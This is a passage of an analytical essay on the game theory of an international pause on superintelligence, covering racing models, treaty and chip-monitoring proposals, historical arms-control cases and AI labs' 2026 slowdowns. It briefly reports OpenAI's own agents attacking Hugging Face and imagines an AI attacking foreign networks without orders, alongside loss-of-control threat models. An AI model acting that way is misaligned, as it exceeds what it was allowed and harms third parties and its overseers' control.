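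Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite polls, open letters and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. These are better evidence about the views of researchers and the public than about those of the American and Chinese governments. President Trump has since rejected a slowdown. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

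*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then racing to build it is dangerous. A rival might attack to stop the project, the developer might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower, or whoever ran the project might overthrow the government at home. States that understood these risks would race only if they expected others to, which makes the problem a stag hunt.

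In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. By the stag-hunt formula, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is at least 1 / (8 + 1), or about 11%. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

That conclusion assumes that holding back alone is almost as good for a state as a mutual race. This is an odd assumption in an argument about decisive military advantage, where the state that holds back would be at its rival's mercy. If holding back alone were worth −50 instead of 0, a state would need to be 86% sure that its rival would hold back too. The game would still be a stag hunt, but the states would need very good verification to cooperate.

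Gan's model and Katzke and Futerman's differ mainly in how risky it is for a country to advance alone. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk were above 34%, advancing alone would be worth less than the 2.5 each country gets when both pause, and the game would become a stag hunt, as it is in Katzke and Futerman's model. Other pairs of models also differ mainly in one assumption.

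| Models | Assumption on which they differ |
|---|---|
| Gan; Katzke and Futerman | How dangerous it is for a state to advance alone |
| Gan; Abraham and colleagues | Whether the time a country has to answer its rival shrinks |
| Gan; Roussel and colleagues | Whether a country that paused can restart when its rival cheats |
| Abraham and colleagues; Roussel and colleagues | Whether holding back against a racing rival reduces the danger |
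| Abraham and colleagues; Katzke and Futerman | Whether the danger always outweighs the gain from being first |
| Roussel and colleagues; Katzke and Futerman | Whether a state that pauses alone can still win safely |

### The argument that the first to superintelligence ends the game

Some advocates of racing think a pause is impossible because the prize is too large and too final. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. The full argument has five steps:

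1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. It stays in control of what it has built.
3. It can finish before its rival discovers the violation and responds.
4. After that there is no later round in which anyone can punish it.
5. Each state knows this about the other, so neither will hold back.

A decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in capability. Katzke and Futerman point out that if progress were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own. The winner would also have to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A rival that saw such an advantage coming might attack the data centres before the project was finished. This threat makes a race harder to win, but it also makes war more likely, including war over a false report. Nobody can test in advance whether winning would bring a decisive advantage, and a government may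 act on that belief even if it is wrong.

Whether a developer could control superintelligence is more doubtful. Katzke and Futerman argue that a developer would be most likely to lose control during the sudden jump needed for a decisive advantage. But a government can accept this and still race. In their example, building superintelligence gives the United States a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back leaves a 20% chance that China builds it, which Washington considers as bad as losing control. Racing is then the better choice, but holding back would be better if a treaty cut China's chance to 5%.

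The claim that nobody can punish the winner is a version of the last-round problem. But the game ends when a state finishes, not when it starts to cheat. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a single event that may happen in any round and ends the game. In their model, if one country accelerates, the other can respond by accelerating from the next round on. Suppose that accelerating alone is worth 2.4, as before, and that short-term profits are the same at either pace. The first to accelerate gets its advantage only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, but it bears the added danger either way. Cooperation can therefore hold if

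c > 2.4 × the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds.

If c is 1, that chance must be below 42%. With the same numbers, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate. The argument against a pause is therefore strongest when superintelligence is close or governments respond slowly. It is weaker against a pause that begins years earlier, though such a pause may have to last longer, which would give computing power more time to grow.

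Even if the first four steps are right, one or both states could still hold back. In Gan's example, each country's best outcome is to advance alone, yet a pause can hold if monitoring is cheap enough. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so the two governments may race anyway. The argument shows why a pause could fail. To show that a pause must fail, the argument's supporters would need to show that a violator could finish before anyone stopped it, which depends partly on the terms of the agreement.

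### Reducing what a violator gains

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for such a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Several existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴.

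The coalition would also track AI chips and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but might achieve half that in training. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 16 would take about four years to reach the amount of computation at which training is banned.

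| Hidden training run | Chips needed to finish in six months | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit | About 130 | About $4 million |
| 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit | About 13,000 | About $400 million |

A violator could exceed the limit by linking about eight small clusters, if it had somewhere to hide them. But to get far ahead, it would have to hide thousands of chips from inspectors and intelligence agencies. The treaty reduces the gain from a small violation and makes a large one easier to find.

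Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations, which would weaken these limits, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to verify, since a research team needs much less equipment than a training run.

In Gan's model, such measures could lengthen the response window. If they slowed the follower's own research by a quarter, its catch-up time at the start of the pause would rise from 12 months to 13.5. If better security halved what the follower learned from the leader, its catch-up time would be 14.9 months. Against an equal that learns nothing from its rival, only slowing its research would help.

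A pause by the United States and China alone would also not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years, compared with around six months for the nearest Chinese company if only the United States paused. They expect the two countries to bring in others by offering security guarantees and access to computing power and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions.

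Chips that enforce the rules could further reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a small security processor to each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. With proof alone, a violator can still use its chips until the others respond. If the processor blocks a forbidden training run, the violator has to defeat the hardware before it gains anything.

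Neither country would trust a processor that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that engineers from both sides could design one together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they thoroughly tested one in every thousand finished devices and always recognised a compromised one, their chance of catching a bad batch would depend on its size.

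| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 130 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, and a batch of about 380 devices would reach that level. A country that needed thousands of compromised chips would almost certainly be caught, but a thief trying to copy a powerful model out of the system might need only one. The countries would also still have to find and register old chips that lack the processor.

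### When inspection threatens security

Inspectors who can confirm that a country is keeping its promises may also learn things that would help its rival in a war. Katzke and Futerman report that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough for the other side to trust the agreement, but if they see too much, the inspected country may prefer an arms race. Khrushchev raised this kind of objection to foreign inspectors at Soviet test sites.

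Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but not the harm from any secrets it might expose. Including that harm would shorten the pause. At a cost of 27 per unit of monitoring, the pause can last until month 18.9, but above 47 it cannot start. If exposure added harm equal to three-quarters of the original 27, no pause would be possible.

This problem is more serious when inspectors cannot easily separate forbidden work from everything else. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that arms control works best when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because superintelligence does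 not exist yet, so nobody depends on it. A country could also keep its training clusters away from the computers its military uses.

A huge data centre is probably hard to hide, but a satellite photograph does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the companies closest to superintelligence do both. Inspectors would need to look at the work itself, which contains commercial and military secrets. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to begin with continuing physical access to the chips, and hope that tamper-resistant devices will later allow fewer visits. The processors that Aarne and Petrie describe would suit this purpose if governments built and trusted them, and if they could confirm that a chip had taken no part in a banned training run without revealing what else it had done.

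### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about the dangers of AI, but they are a long way from an agreement like these. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement a day later used a plainer name for the dialogue, "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

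An incident channel would help most if the race is a stag hunt. If an AI system attacked foreign networks without orders, for example, its government could use the channel to explain before the other government assumed the attack was deliberate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the countries would also need to count chips and admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

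## When similarity and moving first break agreements

The eight cases only partly support the idea that similarity between states is a cause of failure. Two similar states may each refuse to concede during talks, and each may fear that a small head start will put the other in front afterwards. However, the parties that failed to agree usually had similar power but quite different needs.

| Case | Parties | How alike | Gain from defecting first | Detection and answer | Was the gain reversible? | Outside pressure | Outcome |
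|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1922–1936 | 5 | Britain and the US equal in strength, not in needs; Japan weaker | Small, apart from the secret size of the *Yamato* | Two years' notice; three years to build a battleship | Yes, rivals could outbuild Japan | Ships built outside the limits | Battleship limits held for nearly 15 years |
| Mackerel | 6 coastal parties, plus Russia | Equally free to fish, with different stakes | Income and a stronger claim | Quotas public at once; fishing more in reply depletes the stock | Stock can recover; shares tend to stick | Import bans, lost label, buyers | Total agreed, shares not |
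| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | 3 | Two rival superpowers, the US ahead | Months of large atmospheric tests | Announced; over seven months to answer in the atmosphere | Partly, the US tested heavily in 1962 | French tests, Berlin | Broke after 34 months; partial ban in 1963 |
| Climate and ozone | Nearly all states | Very unalike | Lower costs, no strategic lead | Exits public; emissions figures come later | Membership yes, emissions mostly no | Trade bans under Montreal only | Montreal held, Kyoto shrank, nobody followed the US out of Paris |
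| Mine Ban Treaty | 164 before the exits | The five that left were alike | Mines before a possible war, no lead over each other | Six months' notice; no useful answer | Yes, until they lay the mines | Russian threat, campaigners | Five left, no sixth |
| AI safety commitments, 2023 to early 2026 | 7, later 20 or more | The leading few were alike | Freedom from a future pause | Policies public, practice hard to see | Policy yes, lost time no | Investors, weak laws | Frameworks published, pause pledges loosened |
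| AI slowdown, late 2026 | A handful | Leaders a few months apart | Customers, staff and a lead | Pauses announced, training hidden | Unclear | Trump against, employees for | Separate delays, no common limit |
| US–China pause (models only) | 2 | Follower about six months behind | A lead, perhaps a permanent one | Depends on inspectors | Not if the lead is decisive | Other countries catching up | Talks, no agreement |

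In most of the real cases, including Japan, the Soviet Union, the five neighbours and Anthropic, the defector announced its defection, so the others learned of it immediately. The cases differ more in whether anyone could respond usefully than in how quickly the others found out. But the table can't include secret violations that nobody has discovered, so it probably understates how much detection matters.

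### Leaders and small leads

Groups of equals have no obvious member to go first or carry most of the burden. A large country has more reason than a small one to cut pollution alone, because its own citizens make up more of the people its pollution harms. Chen and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, found that larger nations pledged more relative to their national incomes for the Paris climate conference. This fits the argument, though pledges are easier to make than cuts, and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice.

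Amodei similarly argues that a leading company can do more than a follower to move its rivals towards better safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Small leads also matter more between equals. The Washington Treaty gave Britain and the United States equal limits on capital ships, so one extra ship would have put Britain ahead. Japan would have needed another 210,000 tons, or six battleships of the largest permitted size, to match the United States. In Gan's model, two countries with similar computing power have less time to respond to a secret AI programme than a leader and a distant follower.

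### Equal shares as an obvious settlement

In *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, Parson and Zeckhauser (1995) argue that the usual assumption of symmetry makes agreement look too easy. If all parties are identical, every reasonable rule leads to the same equal cuts. Any argument for letting one party do less applies to all of them, and all can be equally stubborn, so they should agree quickly on whatever equal cut is best. Cheating should also be easier to spot when everyone else behaves identically.

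This seems to contradict Fearon's finding that symmetric states may hold out for years. But his states can choose only between two unequal deals, while Parson and Zeckhauser's can split the burden evenly. Parson and Zeckhauser also allow an exception when parties can commit themselves irrevocably, since identical parties may all rush to do so and end up with incompatible commitments.

Unequal parties have more grounds for dispute. Parson and Zeckhauser suggest that Japan could argue for higher carbon emissions because it already uses energy efficiently, the United States because it defends other countries, and Canada because it is large and cold. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, expects each nation to favour principles that reduce its own share of painful cuts.

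A compromise between two principles is hard to defend. Parson and Zeckhauser give the example of three countries cutting in the ratio 1 to 1.32 to 1.73. The numbers are clear but look arbitrary, so each country would keep trying to improve its own. Negotiating limits on power-station emissions country by country once took the European Community five years of twice-weekly meetings. Most environmental agreements instead require the same percentage cut from everyone, or from everyone in a broad group. In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed without much difficulty to phase out a wide class of chemicals completely, because zero was both feasible and an obvious place to stop, whereas there is no such number for mackerel catches or cruisers.

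### Alpha and Beta

In Parson and Zeckhauser's two-country model, inequality helps before an agreement but obstructs the agreement itself. Alpha has three times Beta's population, but their people are identical. At first neither country knows that its emissions do harm, so Alpha emits 75 units and Beta 25. Once they know, each cuts emissions as far as its own interest justifies, and then they negotiate.

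The model leaves the balance between costs and benefits open. Suppose Alpha has three people and Beta has one, and each person's payoff is

25x − x²/2 − 0.01E²,

where x is emissions per person in that country and E is total emissions.

| | Alpha's emissions | Beta's emissions | Alpha's payoff | Beta's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither considers the harm | 75.0 | 25.0 | 638 | 213 |
| Each cuts in its own interest | 60.0 | 23.3 | 692 | 242 |
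| Highest joint payoff | 56.8 | 18.9 | 710 | 237 |

Alpha cuts by 20% on its own and Beta by only 7%. Reaching the highest joint payoff would then require a further 19% from Beta and 5% from Alpha. Alpha would gain about 19 from this and Beta would lose about 5, so Beta would refuse unless Alpha paid it. Alpha could pay Beta enough to leave both better off. Parson and Zeckhauser exclude such payments, but the Montreal Protocol's fund for its poorer members served much the same purpose.

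If the two countries instead agree to cut by equal percentages from 60 and 23.3, they will still disagree about how much to cut. Alpha does best with a 7% cut and Beta with a 15% cut, at which Alpha gains nothing.

If the same four people are divided equally between the countries, total emissions without an agreement are 86.2 units, slightly worse than the 83.3 when Alpha is larger. But an agreement is much easier to make, because each country can cut its emissions from 43.1 to 37.9 and gain 9, with no payment and no argument about fairness.

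### Ten unequal nations

With more than two countries, some can cooperate without the rest. Parson and Zeckhauser model ten nations whose sizes match those of the largest carbon emitters of the 1980s, from the United States down to Colombia. All members cut emissions by the same percentage, and no nation considers joining until every larger one has joined. A coalition is stable if any member that left would end up worse off because enough others would then leave too.

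| Members | Total benefit to all ten | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,743 | – |
| 2 | 1,748 | Yes |
| 3 | 1,751 | No, the third would rather stay out |
| 4 | 1,753 | Yes |
| 9 | 1,759 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,760 | No, the tenth gets 53.7 inside and 54.2 outside |

The fourth nation gets 122.2 as a member. It would get 122.5 if it left and the other three stayed, but the third would then leave too, and the fourth would get only 122.0, so it stays. The nine-nation coalition secures 16 of the 17 units that full cooperation would add, so insisting on the tenth member would gain little.

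The model with unequal states supports large coalitions, while the earlier model of 100 identical states supported only three members. Much of this difference comes from how the models define stability rather than from inequality. If one departure could trigger others in the same way among the 100 identical states, coalitions of 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 99 would be stable.

Inequality does help predict who would leave. In the ten-nation model, the smallest member always leaves first. If one state left a coalition of six identical states, two more would have to leave to reach the next stable size, and all five remaining members would like to be one of the two. Each might then expect others to stay, which makes the threat of a wider collapse less believable.

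Later work also finds that the kind of inequality matters. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) shows that a coalition of every state can survive without payments between members if the states that benefit most can also cut emissions most cheaply. A coalition that maximises its joint payoff gives these states the largest cuts, and they accept because they also receive the largest benefits. The United States was in roughly this position on ozone. The paper reports that researchers had long expected unequal states to form smaller coalitions than equal ones unless they paid each other. With well-designed payments, a coalition of every state can survive under many more kinds of inequality.

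### Experiments with equal and unequal groups

Laboratory experiments can vary inequality while holding other conditions fixed, which is impossible with historical cases. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) did this with more than 1,600 participants in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*. In the two-player games, each pair received 48 units of income per round, split either 24 and 24 or 36 and 12. Over about 20 rounds, players could keep their income or contribute to a common fund.

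In one version, each contribution was multiplied and the pair shared the proceeds equally. Equal pairs contributed about 70% of their income. Pairs in which the richer player was more productive contributed about as much, and earned more because their contributions were worth more. When the poorer player was more productive, contributions fell to about 55%. Both players contributed everything in 43.5% of rounds when the richer player was more productive, compared with 18.3% when the poorer player was.

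In the other version, each player received 20 units if the pair's contributions reached a threshold, and nothing otherwise. Pairs with unequal incomes succeeded less often, whoever was more productive. They did especially badly in the early rounds, when many fell short of the threshold or overshot it.

A calculation with the experiment's numbers suggests why. Suppose both players are equally productive and must contribute 24 units between them.

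| Rule for sharing the cost | Payoffs with incomes of 24 and 24 | Payoffs with incomes of 36 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 32 and 32 | 44 and 20 |
| Equal percentages | 32 and 32 | 38 and 26 |

Equal amounts and equal percentages are the same rule when players have equal incomes. When incomes differ, the richer player gains 6 from equal amounts and the poorer gains 6 from equal percentages. Governments arguing over mackerel shares have the same problem.

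Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of four. The experiments are good evidence that inequality can make it harder to divide a task. But no player could gain a permanent lead or leave the group, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether equals are more likely to defect early.

The same distinction applies to the two naval stalemates. Each side had a reason to hold out because their needs differed, and each was able to because their power was similar.

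### When parties defect early

The test moratorium best supports the view that a party defects early when its gain will last even after the others respond. The Soviet Union completed a large series of atmospheric tests before the United States could begin a comparable one. The Mine Ban Treaty is harder to explain this way, because the five neighbours left together and gained nothing over one another.

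A slow response should also encourage defection, and the 1961 tests support this. The mackerel fishery is harder to explain this way, because a quick response does little to deter defection if it harms the party that responds, or if the party that defects first gains a stronger claim anyway.

Fear of complying alone is a separate motive, and Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the clearest example. OpenAI's behaviour six months later is harder to explain by this fear. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work only days after Anthropic insisted it did not need to slow down.

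Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, but a party in one would not hold back alone. Its own agents' attack on Hugging Face had just frightened OpenAI, so when it paused it may for a time have thought that continuing was worse than losing ground. The pause was also partial and short. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had also paused some training after its own incidents, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's example influenced Anthropic.

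### When parties reach a stalemate

Parties are more likely to reach a stalemate if several standards of fairness seem reasonable and each favours a different party. The mackerel dispute is the strongest example. The main exception is the Montreal Protocol, which very unequal countries agreed on. However, they had an obvious target (zero), trade penalties for countries that stayed out, and money for poorer members, so the agreement does not show that inequality is harmless by itself.

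Equal bargaining strength also seems to matter. Neither Britain nor the United States could make the other concede at Geneva in 1927. Japan, which had more to lose from a naval race, had accepted a smaller share in 1922. But the Faroe Islands held out for a far larger share of the mackerel even though the much stronger EU banned their fish. A small state can be a strong bargainer if it cares more about the issue or can keep earning money while the talks continue.

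That suggests another condition, that delay does the parties little harm, and mackerel is again the best example. The Geneva conference does not fit this condition well, because failure meant paying for cruisers that both treasuries would have preferred not to build, and the delegates still went home after six weeks without an agreement.

The short-lived London treaty of 1930 gives some support to Fearon's result that states hold out longer when the terms will last. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is evidence against it. That treaty had no expiry date, but negotiators finished it within weeks once Khrushchev had accepted a ban that did not cover underground tests. Its three-month exit clause may have made the commitment feel less permanent.

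### What the choice of cases hides

Most of these cases attracted attention because something went wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 agreements are between similar parties, and 30% of agreements fail, whether or not the parties are similar. Of the 30 failures, 24 involve similar parties. Someone who studied only the failures would find similarity in 80% of them and might blame it, although it made no difference.

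The agreements that held are of some help because they show success under comparable conditions. But they are also famous cases, chosen for their lessons. Most multilateral treaties never lose a member, as Helfer's count showed, and a fair test would need to sample those treaties. If Parson and Zeckhauser are right that identical parties settle quickly, agreements between such parties are especially likely to go unnoticed.

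No pair in the table was truly symmetric, either. The five neighbours were nearly alike in their fear of Russia, but they were not rivals. Of the two Cold War rivals, the United States had better weapons and a more open society than the Soviet Union. Anyone who wants to call two parties alike, or unlike, can usually choose a measure that supports the claim.

Domestic politics and outside threats explain several outcomes at least as well as the advantage of moving first does. Japanese nationalists resented the naval ratios, American presidents disagreed about climate policy, and the Baltic states feared invasion. Even in the 1961 case, the Berlin crisis helps explain the timing. None of the eight cases is a clear example of a party breaking a working agreement mainly to get ahead of an equal. The cases are so few and so different that several explanations will fit them equally well, and the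 US–China pause, which has the most exact numbers, has not happened.

### What applies to AI companies

The fear of holding back alone and the importance of small leads both carry over well from states to companies. The companies also disagree about how to measure a slowdown, and each measure would restrain some more than others.

Companies can ask an outside authority to restrain them all, which states can rarely do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI companies asking governments and other outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. A company can want a rule that binds it, provided the rule also binds its competitors.

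At the end of November, American law still did not limit the pace of AI development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that calls for new restrictions were growing and that the balance of power in Washington would soon change. Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that American states could exceed. Companies may therefore face several enforcers, or none for some time.

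Employees also have more influence over these companies than officials usually have over a treaty. According to Fortune, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the July letter on pacing within hours of its publication. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both companies of racing towards systems that people might be unable to control. Resignations can embarrass a company and deprive it of skilled staff, but they may also leave it with fewer people who want to slow down.

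While foreign developers are still racing, a badly designed American law could make matters worse. Gan simulates a limit on monthly risk that applies only to the leading country. Without foreign rivals in the simulation, the limit cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a foreign follower racing, it raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down when its models are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. A different rule, which fixes the leader's computing at 5% for capability research and 25% for safety from the start, lowers the worldwide chance to 41%. These percentages depend on assumed risks, but the ranking of the two rules shows that it matters when a company slows down, as well as by how much.
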